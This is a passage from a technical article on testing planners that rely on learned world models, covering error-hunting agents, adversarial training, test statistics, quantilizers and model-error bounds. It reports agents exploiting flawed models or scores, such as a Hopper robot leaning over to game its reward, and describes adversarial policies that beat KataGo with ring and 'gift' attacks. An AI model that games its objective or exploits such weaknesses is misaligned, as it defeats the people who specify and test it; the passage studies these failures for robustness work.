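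On this view, the extra errors found by hunting matter only if the goals, starting states or search budget change. This is mostly right for plans that the model overrates, but less convincing for plans that it underrates. If the model wrongly treats a door as shut, for example, it underrates routes through that door, and the robot can perform badly from the first day.

How often the conditions change depends on the product. A warehouse robot may get a new destination every minute, but if these come from a known list, a tester can run the planner on a representative sample of them. A household robot that takes spoken requests has no such list. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) makes a similar distinction for training, describing a model that fits only the agent's own behaviour as tolerable for a single task but not when the environment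 changes.

Developers may also change the budget without thinking of it as a change to the system. A faster chip might let the robot run 60 rounds of CEM in the time that 30 used to take. On the Wall task, the longer search made CEM's plans worse, with the same model and goals.

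## What happened when planning and error-hunting were compared?

In the invented corridor example, a planner and an error-hunter find different errors. Experiments give only indirect evidence of how common this is, because the closest ones each changed something besides the agent's objective. The closest is the Minecraft study by Güzel and colleagues, which compared an error-hunting agent with one that just plays the game.

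### An error-hunter in Minecraft

The world model in this study generates video from a few opening frames and the player's keyboard and mouse actions. Güzel and colleagues first trained it on recordings of people looking for caves, then trained a hunter to find its errors. The hunter starts as a copy of VPT, a policy that can already play Minecraft. It plays an episode in the real game, the model predicts that episode from the same actions, and the hunter's reward depends on how much the prediction differs from the game.

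The score for an episode τ is

score(τ) = z(latent error) + λ z(motion error) + Δ

where z gives the number of standard deviations by which an error exceeds the average for the stored episodes. The latent error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and the real latent states. The motion error compares how each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next, because a predicted frame can look right and still show the wrong movement. In one clip, three standard measures of appearance hardly distinguished two models whose motion errors differed by a factor of two to three. The last term, Δ, is the change in an episode's latent error since its previous scoring, so episodes that the model has learned to predict lose priority.

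The hunter maximizes this score minus c times its KL divergence from the anchor, a frozen copy of VPT. (The paper's step-by-step algorithm instead rewards the hunter for latent error alone and uses the full score to decide which episodes to keep.) After every 24 episodes, the model trains on an equal mix of stored episodes and the original recordings, and the hunter continues against the updated model.

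Extra training could improve the model even without a hunter. The study therefore included a baseline with the same loop and the same amount of training, in which the unchanged VPT policy played all the episodes. Lower numbers are better in every row:

| Test | Before | Baseline | Hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent error on failures that other hunters found | 0.826 | 0.727 | 0.685 |
| Latent error on human play in three new tasks | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
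| The same, hardest 10% of clips | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| Visual difference from the real game after 200 frames | 0.743 | 0.745 | 0.695 |

In the first row, ordinary play produced about 70% of the total improvement, and hunting added the rest. This test also favours the hunter, because the failures in it, though not used in training, were found by hunters of the same kind. On human play, the hunter's advantage over the baseline was 2.5% overall and 1.6% on the hardest clips. Güzel and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. They also reported different configurations on different tests, depending on what they expected each one to be good at. The hunter's clearest advantage was in long predictions, which ordinary play barely improved, but that test used only 30 clips.

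The study also labelled each short stretch of play with one of 384 combinations of camera turning speed and held buttons, such as turning quickly while sprinting forwards and sidestepping. The hunters' stored episodes contained 27 combinations that appeared in neither the human recordings nor the baseline's episodes. On these, the hunter-trained model's latent error was 4.5% lower than the baseline's, and its motion error was 9.1% lower.

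The number 27 should be treated with some caution because it compares the pooled episodes of all the hunters with a single baseline store of 256, so the hunters had several times as many chances to produce a rare combination. Several combinations of actions may also expose the same fault in the model, so a new combination isn't necessarily a new error.

The most weakly anchored hunter, with c at 0.5, contributed none of the 27 new combinations. Late in training it jerked the camera about twice as much as the others, and the errors in its stored episodes stayed high while those of the other hunters fell. It was the most successful hunter by its own score but found the least variety. The most tightly anchored hunter, with c at 1.5, also contributed fewer new combinations than the one with c at 1.0.

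These results show that a hunter can reach actions that ordinary play doesn't. They don't show that the hunter reaches errors a planner would miss, because VPT isn't a planner. VPT chooses its actions without using the world model, so it isn't more likely to follow a plan because the model overrates it. The study also didn't test whether any agent plans better with the improved model.

### A planner's own plans against perturbed data

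Parthasarathy and colleagues did use a planner. In a December 2025 study, they tried two ways of fine-tuning DINO-WM to make gradient-based planning work better with it.

The first, *Online World Modeling*, takes the start and end of a recorded trajectory and has the planner search for actions that lead from one to the other. The simulator then executes those actions, and the method adds them and their true outcome to the training data. This tests the world model on actions its own planner chose and trains it to correct the errors it makes on them.

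The second, *Adversarial World Modeling*, needs neither the planner nor the simulator. It takes a recorded step, consisting of a latent state z, an action a and the next latent state z′, and looks for small changes to the inputs that make the prediction miss z′ by as much as possible:

maximize ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

Here f is the world model, and δ_z and δ_a must stay within fixed limits. The model is then trained to predict z′ from the changed inputs. Avoiding the simulator saves time. On the Wall task, Parthasarathy and colleagues needed about 4.5 seconds to run 25 steps in the simulator and 0.03 seconds in the world model.

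With the Adam planner and no replanning, these were the success rates:

| Task | Original model | Trained on the planner's plans | Trained on perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 54% | 52% | 82% |
| PointMaze | 24% | 14% | 70% |
| Wall | 10% | 18% | 34% |

With replanning, the perturbed data still gave the highest success rates, 92% to 94% on all three tasks. The planner's own plans raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88% and made no difference on the other two tasks.

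This is not clear evidence in favor of error-hunting, because the method perturbs the inputs but keeps their old labels. Suppose a recording shows the door robot starting at position 3, taking a step of length 1 and ending at position 4. The method might lengthen the step to 1.1. The robot would then end at 4.1, but the label is still 4. If the model correctly predicts 4.1, the method counts an error of 0.1 and trains the model to predict 4.

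The method looks for inputs where a small change moves the prediction far from the recorded outcome, whether or not the prediction is wrong. Training on these inputs makes the model less sensitive to small changes. Plots of the planning cost on PushT show a smoother surface after this training, with a wider basin around the best plan, so a planner that follows the slope of the cost is less likely to get stuck.

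The advantage mostly disappears with CEM, which doesn't use slopes. Without replanning, the planner's own plans gave 90% on PushT and the perturbed data gave 94%. On PointMaze, they gave 62% and 88%, while the original model already achieved 90%. The planner's own plans did better on Wall, with 54% against 30%. The original model achieved 32% on Wall in the same group's tests, although Zhou and colleagues had reported 74%.

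The two methods also trained on different amounts of data. On PushT, the perturbed version used 20,000 trajectories and the planner-run version used 6,000. On PointMaze, they used 2,000 and 500, respectively. On Wall, both used 1,920, but the perturbed version trained on them twice.

Success rates are a poor way to count errors. Parthasarathy and colleagues also measured prediction error directly on PushT, and found that the original model was less accurate on the planner's actions than on recorded ones. After training on the planner's own plans, the model was more accurate on the planner's actions than on recorded ones, yet the success rate with Adam fell from 54% to 52%.

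### Data from doing a task and data from exploring

Researchers have more often compared objectives as ways of collecting training data. Plan2Explore (2020) rewards an agent for reaching states where several predictors disagree. This sends the agent to places that the task wouldn't, but it isn't quite error-hunting, since the predictors can agree and all be wrong. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used Plan2Explore in a comparison across 31 tasks. The agent, DreamerV3, learns a world model and trains a policy inside it.

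One agent pursued the task and collected its own data as it learned. A second agent trained on all of that data without collecting any more, and it did worse on many of the tasks. Its policy exploited errors in the model in places the first agent had rarely or never visited, and it collected no new data that could correct them. In a simple maze, the typical cell on the first agent's final path had 650 visits in the data, compared with about 55 for the second agent's path.

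In a stricter version of the experiment, another agent received the same batches of data in the same order and differed only in its initial random weights. It still did worse. This is a problem for anyone who tests with a retrained copy of the deployed agent, because two agents with the same design, goal and training data can still end up in different parts of the model.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the task data with data from Plan2Explore. Agents that trained on this data without collecting any more generally outperformed the Plan2Explore agent's own task policy, and on some tasks they matched an agent that had pursued the task from the start. The exploration data covered a wider range of situations, so a policy was less likely to end up in an unfamiliar one. On two hard tasks, making a four-legged robot run and making a robot arm pick up and place an object, pure exploration data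 did much worse than task data because much of it was irrelevant to the task.

They also tried a mixture of the two objectives:

reward = w_task × task reward + w_expl × disagreement

with weights that add up to 1. The best weight for exploration was 0.5 for the running robot and 0.9 for the maze and the robot arm. As with the anchor in Minecraft, some of each was better than either extreme, and the right balance depended on the task.

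The same study contains good evidence for using an agent to find its own model's errors. Every 5,000 steps, an agent ran its current policy for four episodes and measured the model's error. If that error was more than 1.35 times the error on the stored data, the agent collected 2,000 more steps with its own policy. On average this added less than 6% to the stored data, which was enough to bring performance back to the level of an agent that collects all its own data.

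Chen and colleagues measured how well agents performed, but not which errors each kind of data exposed. DreamerV3 also acts through a trained policy and doesn't search for a plan at every step. The study therefore supports testing a model on the behaviour of the agent that will use it, but it doesn't show how much searching for errors would have added.

### Random actions and the agent's own

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, October 2026) compared prediction errors directly, testing three families of world models on three simple control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm.

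Their measure, *latent rollout consistency*, starts from the first state of an episode and lets the model predict several steps ahead without seeing what happens. It then compares the predicted latent state with the one that the model computes from the real observation:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the real latent states)

A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the model does no better than always predicting the average.

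They calculated consistency once on random actions, designed to cover a wide range of states, and once on the actions of each model's controller. Two of the model families use a trained policy as their controller, and the third, LeWM, uses a planner. Consistency was equal or lower on the controller's actions than on random actions in every case except LeWM on the arm task with camera images. In that case, consistency collapsed within a few steps on random actions but levelled off near 0.7 on the planner's actions.

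R² can be lower without the errors being larger, because a controller that is good at its task visits a narrower range of states, which reduces the variance in the formula. If the mean squared error is 0.1, R² is 0.9 when the variance is 1 but 0.5 when the variance is 0.2. The results still suggest that a test on broad random data can overstate how well a model distinguishes the outcomes of the agent's own actions. Random actions also can't replace an error-hunter, because they aren't directed toward the errors they come across.

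The study gives another reason not to judge a world model by its agent's success. TD-MPC2, one of the three families, earned high rewards on the pendulum and the cart from camera images, although its predictions 30 steps ahead were poor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed its learned reward, value and policy components and planned with the predicted dynamics alone. Its reward dropped sharply on those two tasks because the removed components had been compensating for a bad world model.

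### A weakness that self-play left in place

The most striking case comes from Go, a board game where two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both outputs to explore how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits*. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

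KataGo learned by *self-play*, playing against itself and improving from the results. Self-play should be good at exposing weaknesses, since an equally strong opponent takes advantage of every mistake it detects. Idealized versions have been proven to converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit.

Wang and colleagues kept nearly the same training method but changed the opponent. Their adversary always played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They call this *victim-play*. The adversary still aims to win, but its opponent is much stronger and never adapts, so the practical way to win is to find that opponent's mistakes. The adversary became so specialized that it loses to human amateurs.

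The first adversary was trained with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The researchers then patched KataGo so it would not pass in such positions, and trained the adversary again.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes a new adversary that exploits a deeper weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo treats as nearly indestructible. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack is simple enough that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers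 and an amateur player, learned it and repeatedly beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The adversary used only 600 visits per move. KataGo used anywhere from no search to 10 million visits per move, and even at 10 million it lost 72% of the games. More search with the same evaluation reduced the problem but didn't solve it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that self-play missed this because playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration. When KataGo plays itself, both sides presumably rate the ring as safe, so neither is likely to attack it. For the attacking side, this is the same kind of error as wrongly treating a door as shut. The program underrates the attack, so a search for good moves avoids it.

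### How the defences held up

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022. The retrained program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against later versions in 2023 and 2024, and each time they found an attack that worked.

They also built their own defence over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo to resist the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat all eight earlier adversaries, but it often lost to the ninth and to a new adversary that had started from an early version of the original attack and had not been trained in the intermediate rounds.

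| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, patched against early passing | Original ring attack | None | 100% |
| 2022, patched against early passing | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 96% |
| 2022, without the patch | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
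| May 2024, trained on further positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | New adversary | 512 | 81% |

Most of these attacks are variations on the ring. The differences are slight to a human player, who would find each variant about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's training on one variant didn't carry over reliably to the next. The "gift" attack is different. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid that move because it would repeat an earlier position.

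The training did make attacks harder. Adversaries' win rates at high search budgets are lower than they were against the undefended program, and the new adversary in the last row took much more compute to train as KataGo's search increased. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. The new version played at a professional level but still lost to ring attacks. These results date from June 2024, and later versions of KataGo may be more robust.

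Unlike the robots, KataGo uses the exact rules of Go, so it always correctly predicts the board after a given move. Its flaw is in how it evaluates the resulting position. Even in the gift attack, one of the network's inputs marks the moves that the repetition rule forbids. The equivalent in the door robot would be a fault in the score, with every movement predicted correctly. KataGo's search does make one uncertain prediction, that its opponent will choose moves as KataGo would, and this is wrong against the adversary.

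The Go results therefore provide little evidence about how often planners miss errors in learned dynamics. They show that a system can search extremely well for good moves and still miss a serious weakness, which a similar system can find with a fraction of the compute when it has a fixed opponent to beat.

### One planner, one budget, two objectives

These studies suggest that neither kind of search can simply replace the other. In Minecraft and Go, a search aimed at a particular model or opponent reached situations that ordinary behaviour had missed. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, an agent's own behaviour exposed gaps that a much larger dataset hadn't filled. But none of these studies gave the same planner both objectives, so they don't show how many errors both searches would find.

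In the missing experiment, a tester would run CEM twice on the same problems with DINO-WM, using the same starting distribution and 30 rounds of 300 samples each time. One run would plan as usual, and the other would search for the largest gaps between predicted and true cost. Searching for gaps needs far more simulator runs, so the tester should also compare the two when both use the same number of simulator runs.

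It is harder to decide when two searches have found the same error. The mistake in Wall's training data, for example, affects almost every plan. If each plan counts as a separate error, the two searches will hardly ever agree, because they rarely produce identical actions. If the underlying fault counts as one error, both will probably find it at the first attempt. A workable rule would be to treat two failures as the same error if one repair removes both. Tian and colleagues did something similar when they corrected the stored positions, which removed most of CEM's adversarial plans on Wall.

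The percentage of overlap depends on which list of faults it is measured against. Suppose the planner finds 20 faults, the hunter finds 50, and 15 appear on both lists. The hunter has found 75% of the planner's faults, but the planner has found only 30% of the hunter's. A developer who wants to test with a hunter instead of the planner needs the 75% figure, because the deployed planner is known to act on the five faults that the hunter missed.

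## What does a clean test prove about the deployed planner?

Suppose a tester runs the unchanged planner on thousands of problems, executes each plan against a good reference, and finds no bad plan. A *bad plan* is one that breaks a rule the tester fixed in advance, such as that the robot must not hit anything. This result puts an upper limit on how often the planner returns bad plans, and the more runs the tester does without finding one, the lower the limit. The limit applies as long as the problems and the planner stay the same.

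### The rule of three

Let b be the unknown probability that a full run, from the starting state to the end of the task, includes a bad plan. If the runs are independent, the probability that m of them are all clean is (1 − b)ᵐ. The tester looks for the value of b at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − b)ᵐ = 0.05, so b ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

A planner whose rate b was above 3/m would pass the test less than 5% of the time, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that b is at most 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

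After 3,000 clean runs, the upper limit on b is 0.1% per run. But a deployed robot may make 1,000 runs. If b is 0.1%, the chance of at least one bad plan among them is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. For that chance to be 1%, b must be no more than about 0.001%, and establishing that limit takes about 300,000 clean runs.

Parthasarathy and colleagues needed about 4.5 seconds to simulate 25 steps on the Wall task. At that speed, 300,000 runs of one plan each would take 16 days on one machine, not counting the planning. Physical robots are slower. In *Back on Track*'s hardware experiment, a robot arm had 30 seconds to open a lunchbox, and 300,000 attempts of that length would take 104 days without a break.

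Published tests are far smaller. In the experiments by Tian and colleagues, CEM with DINO-WM had an adversarial rate of 0% on both PushT and PointMaze, but it had solved only 46 PushT problems and 50 PointMaze problems. Both results are compatible with a true rate of about 6%, the rate they measured for JEPA-WM on PushT. Executing the plan from every round doesn't increase m, because the 30 plans for one problem depend on each other. The 4,440 executions on Wall therefore count as 148 runs.

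The limit also assumes that the tester recognizes a bad plan. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three when none of more than 30 patients had a given side effect, but it also considers how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the reference detects only half of all bad plans, the limit doubles to 6/m. Even a million clean runs provide no evidence about the vase beside the door if the reference doesn't record what happens to it.

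### Why clean proposals prove less

A tester might execute random samples from the proposal distribution instead of the planner's final plans. Suppose a share p of all proposals is bad. The planner draws n of them and executes the one with the best predicted score. It can execute a bad plan only if at least one of the n is bad, so

P(bad plan) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.1%, this limit is about 10% for 100 candidates and 26% for 300. For 10,000 candidates it is above 99.99%, which is too high to be useful. The true probability can be anywhere between zero and the limit. The planner avoids every bad plan if the model scores them all poorly and a good alternative is available. If the model overrates every bad plan, the planner executes one whenever it draws one.

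To limit the rate to 0.1% per run with 300 candidates, the tester has to show that p is below about 0.00033%, which takes 900,000 clean proposals. That means executing every candidate from 3,000 searches, whereas a test of the whole planner executes only the winner of each. But the limit doesn't depend on how the planner scores its candidates, so it still holds when the robot gets a new goal, as long as the proposals and the definition of a bad plan stay the same.

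This argument works for random shooting, which draws all its candidates from one distribution. But CEM draws only its first 300 from the starting distribution. Suppose that any push stronger than 5 is bad, and that CEM starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About three pushes in ten million are that strong, so if all 9,000 candidates came from the starting distribution, the chance of even one bad push would be 0.26%. But if the model gives stronger pushes slightly better scores, each refit raises the mean. Once the mean reaches 4, with the same standard deviation, 16% of pushes are bad, or about 48 of the next 300. So even knowing the first-round proposals perfectly would not let us bound how often CEM proposes bad pushes in later rounds.

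Even if the tester samples proposals from every round, the test can miss the plan that CEM executes. That plan is the average of CEM's final distribution, and CEM may never have scored it. For example, suppose half of the last candidates pass a pillar on the left and half pass it on the right. These candidates may all be good, but their average leads straight into the pillar.

### Planners that limit their own selection

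A planner can be designed so that a test of its proposals does limit its bad plans. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design, the *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10%.

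Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the property that makes this useful. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. If a share p of the base distribution is bad, the quantilizer takes a bad action with probability at most p/q. When p is 0.1%, that probability is at most 1% for a 0.1-quantilizer and 10% for a 0.01-quantilizer. Expected harm is also at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for the first and 100 times for the second. Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit achieves a higher expected utility.

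*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who picks at random will very likely get a good apple, even if they can't vouch for any particular one, but someone who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing only among bad ones.

The first round of CEM is close to quantilization. If CEM stopped there and executed one of its best 30 candidates at random, a bad plan would be at most ten times as likely as among the proposals. But CEM repeats the selection. If each round drew only from the best tenth of the previous distribution, a bad plan could be up to 100 times as likely after two rounds and 1,000 times as likely after three. With p at 0.1%, the upper limit after three rounds would be 100%. Refitting a normal distribution removes even this guarantee, because the new distribution can favour plans outside the best tenth.

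The limit depends on the random choice. Carey points out that when the range of actions is continuous, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the limit doesn't cover a planner that always returns one particular action. It also doesn't cover a planner that adds a penalty for unusual behaviour to its score and then returns the best plan, though such a penalty may work well in practice.

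Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one of them, the score rewarded a one-legged robot called Hopper for leaning forward instead of for moving forward without falling. Agents that fully optimized this score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better on the true objective than the full optimizers on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of human demonstrations only on Hopper, with q at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Carey also notes that Mishra and colleagues independently arrived at quantilization in 2017 as a way to plan with a learned world model.

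A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* asks where people could get a distribution they can trust. For a robot's planner, the tester can measure p by executing proposals, but a distribution of random actions may contain so few useful plans that even its best tenth is poor. The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer makes many decisions in a row. If a robot uses a 0.1-quantilizer ten times, a particular harmful sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution.

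*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safety measure, because it restricts all planning equally. This objection is reasonable when the world model is accurate, but weaker when a longer search makes the plans worse, as on Wall.

### What has to stay the same

The rule of three applies to a particular planner on a particular distribution of problems. The starting states, goals, search budget, replanning and model version must therefore be the same in the test and in deployment. Researchers have measured how some of these changes affect success:

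| Change | System | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting positions of the arm vary 50% more | Robot arm with corrective planner (*Back on Track*) | 80.9% | 62.5% |
| One round of planning instead of three | DINO-WM and DDP-WM on Wall and PointMaze (*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*) | 94.5% | 70.2% |
| 900 candidates per round instead of 300 | LeWM on Cube, CEM (Tian and colleagues) | 64% | 59% |
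| New normalization statistics in the model | LeWM on TwoRoom, CEM (Tian and colleagues) | 77% | 76% |
| Executing a sampled plan instead of the average | JEPA-WM on Wall, MPPI (Tian and colleagues) | 60% | 56% |

The differences in the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance, but they show how easily a test can cover a slightly different system from the one deployed. Tian and colleagues report a 32% adversarial rate for the MPPI planner released with JEPA-WM. A developer who relied on that rate would be relying on a test of the wrong plans, because it comes from the average plan and the released planner executes a sampled one.

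The LeWM result also shows why a new model version, including a repaired one, needs a new test even if it looks better. Recomputing the statistics that the network uses to normalize its internal values cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but CEM's adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%.

With replanning, each new plan starts wherever the last one left the robot. A tester who checks only first plans misses most of those states, so each test run has to include all the replanning the deployed robot would do.

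If only the starting states have changed, the tester can sometimes adjust the old limit instead of repeating the test. Let b(s) be the probability of a bad plan from starting state s. The overall rate in deployment is the average of b(s) over the deployed starting states, so

b_deployed = Σ P_deployed(s) b(s) ≤ R × b_test, where R = max P_deployed(s)/P_test(s)

Suppose 1% of test runs but 20% of deployed runs start beside a glass door. The largest ratio, R, is then 20, so the limit of 0.1% rises to 2%.

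This is the worst case, in which every bad plan starts beside the door. Only 30 of the 3,000 test runs started there, and by the rule of three, 30 clean runs give an upper limit of 10% on the error rate for those starts. If 20% of the deployed runs start beside the door, the upper limit on the overall rate is 2%. The most efficient way to lower this limit is to run more tests from beside the door. If the test included no such starts, R is infinite and the old result gives no limit.

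The same formula works for a change in how often the robot gets each goal. It doesn't work for a new search budget or model version, because those change b(s) itself.

### A limit for every planner at once

If someone can show that the model is accurate enough everywhere, the result covers every planner, including ones nobody has built yet. The basic result of this kind is the *simulation lemma* (Kearns and Singh, 2002).

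It concerns an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Each step's reward counts slightly less than the one before, by a factor γ. The number h = 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter, and it is also the highest possible total reward. If γ is 0.99, for example, h is 100. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, for any state and action. If the model gets the rewards right, then for any policy

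|value in the model − value in reality| ≤ δh(h − 1)

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this limit is often much too high. It adds a new error of δ at every step, as if all the earlier probability were still in the right place, and over a long horizon the errors add up to more than 100%. They calculate instead how much of the predicted distribution still overlaps with the true one. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ, the same formula that Dalrymple and colleagues use to show how model error weakens a safety proof. The improved limit is

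|value in the model − value in reality| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

For a horizon of 100 steps, the two limits are:

| Model error δ | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 2% | 198 | 66.4 |

The original limit of 198 is uninformative because the total reward can't exceed 100. No formula based on δ and h alone can improve on the new limit, because some models reach it. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step for staying on a ledge, and in reality it never falls. If the model predicts a chance δ of falling off for good at each step, its error exactly equals the new limit.

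When a planner chooses the best policy in the model, the possible loss doubles, because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the truly best one, each by up to the limit. With δ at 0.1% and a horizon of 100, the chosen policy could be up to 18 points worse than the best one.

A clean test of the planner can't supply δ, because δ covers every state and action, including those the planner never tries. Running the planner can measure the model's errors along the planner's own path, which are the only errors that affect the predicted value of its behaviour. But the planner's loss compared with the best policy also depends on the model's errors about that policy, which the planner may never try.

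### Every imperfect model ranks some policies wrongly

A small δ limits the size of the model's errors but doesn't guarantee that the model ranks policies correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it reverses the true order of even one pair of policies. The paper's main theorem covers any set that contains a policy and all slight variations of it. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless its ranking of the policies exactly matches the true one, or the policies all have the same value, either in the model or in reality. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

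A simplified example shows why. Suppose a policy has two adjustable settings, x and y. Its real value is x + y, and the model's estimate is x + 1.1y. Lowering x by 1.05 and raising y by 1 reduces the real value by 0.05 but increases the estimate by 0.05. An adjustment like this is possible wherever the two values don't increase in exactly the same direction. The harder part of the proof shows that if they do increase in the same direction everywhere, they rank all policies identically.

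Since a reversal this small may not matter, the paper also defines a stricter version. A model is *ε-exploitable* if the model and reality disagree about which of two policies is better, and each prefers its own choice by more than ε. For this to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. Lobel and Parr's limit rules that out when the horizon is short enough. The longest horizon for which this works is the *safe horizon*:

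H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Suppose δ is 1% and the designer tolerates reversals of up to ε = 1, the most the agent can earn in one step. Then H = (2 + √400)/2 = 11, so no reversal can be larger than 1 if the effective horizon is at most 11 steps. To extend the safe horizon to 101 steps, δ would have to fall to 0.01%, so a horizon about 10 times as long requires a model 100 times as accurate. A simpler but slightly too cautious rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps in the first case and 100 in the second.

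### What the theorem leaves open

A reversal affects the planner only if it changes which policy ranks highest, so the theorem doesn't mean that every planner with an imperfect model will fail. A planner can complete 3,000 clean runs with a model that is exploitable in the theorem's sense. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to pose meaningful safety concerns.

Planning beyond the safe horizon isn't necessarily dangerous either, because the formula allows for the worst possible model with a given δ. In the paper's example of such a model, one action is safe, the other has a chance δ of ending all future reward, and the model swaps them. A model whose errors are spread over unimportant details could have the same δ without misleading the planner. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't directly cover robots that choose from a continuous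 range of movements, like those in the Wall task.

A safe horizon is also a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. The definition of ε-exploitation excludes cases where the model assigns nearly equal values to two policies but one is really much worse. With a horizon of 11, δ at 1% and ε at 1, the planner could still score up to 2 points out of 11 below the best policy.

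## What happens after the errors found are repaired?

Suppose a tester runs the planner 3,000 times and finds one bad plan. If the developer leaves the model alone, the result still puts an upper limit on the rate of bad plans, about 0.16% per run at 95% confidence. If the developer repairs the model, the rate will probably fall, but the limit no longer applies, because the 3,000 runs tested the old model. The planner's best plan under the repaired model may depend on another error. In the corridor example, correcting the prediction for plan B led the planner to choose D, whose prediction was also wrong.

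### How far a repair spreads

A very narrow repair would preserve most of the old results. Suppose the planner compares a fixed list of plans, and the repair only raises the predicted cost of one bad plan. The planner's choice then changes only on problems where it used to pick that plan.

Real repairs are rarely this narrow. A repair can also lower a predicted cost, for example when the model learns that a door is actually open. The planner may then take a new route on problems it used to solve safely. Because a neural network uses the same weights for many predictions, training it on one failure can also change what it predicts elsewhere.

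Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) measured this side effect in *RENEW*. They repaired small world models using labels that mark which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. People would eventually supply the labels, but in these tests a program that knew the true dynamics did. On the puzzle game Sokoban, 100,000 labels spread evenly over starting states raised the model's prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043. When the same number of labels went mainly to states where several copies of the model disagreed, the error fell to 0.026. In one maze, the evenly spread labels raised the share of correct predictions from 86.8% to 88.6%, but the model got a few transitions wrong that it had previously predicted correctly.

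Unless a repair makes the ranking perfect, at least one reversal remains, because the theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies to the repaired model.

### Collect, refit, replan

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned repeated repair into an algorithm with a guarantee. They adapted DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced for training a policy to imitate an expert. Their version for world models works like this:

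1. Choose an *exploration distribution* ν, a fixed source of states and actions, such as an expert's flights.
2. Start with a rough model and have the planner find the policy with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Collect a batch of real transitions. With probability one half, take a state and action from ν. Otherwise, run the current policy and record a step that it reaches.
4. Add the batch to all the earlier data and refit the model on everything.
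5. Replan with the new model and go back to step 3.

The policy's half of each batch is an on-policy check of the current model. Once the model trains on the batch, the batch can no longer be used to test it.

The guarantee compares the policies π₁ to π_N from N rounds with any other policy π′:

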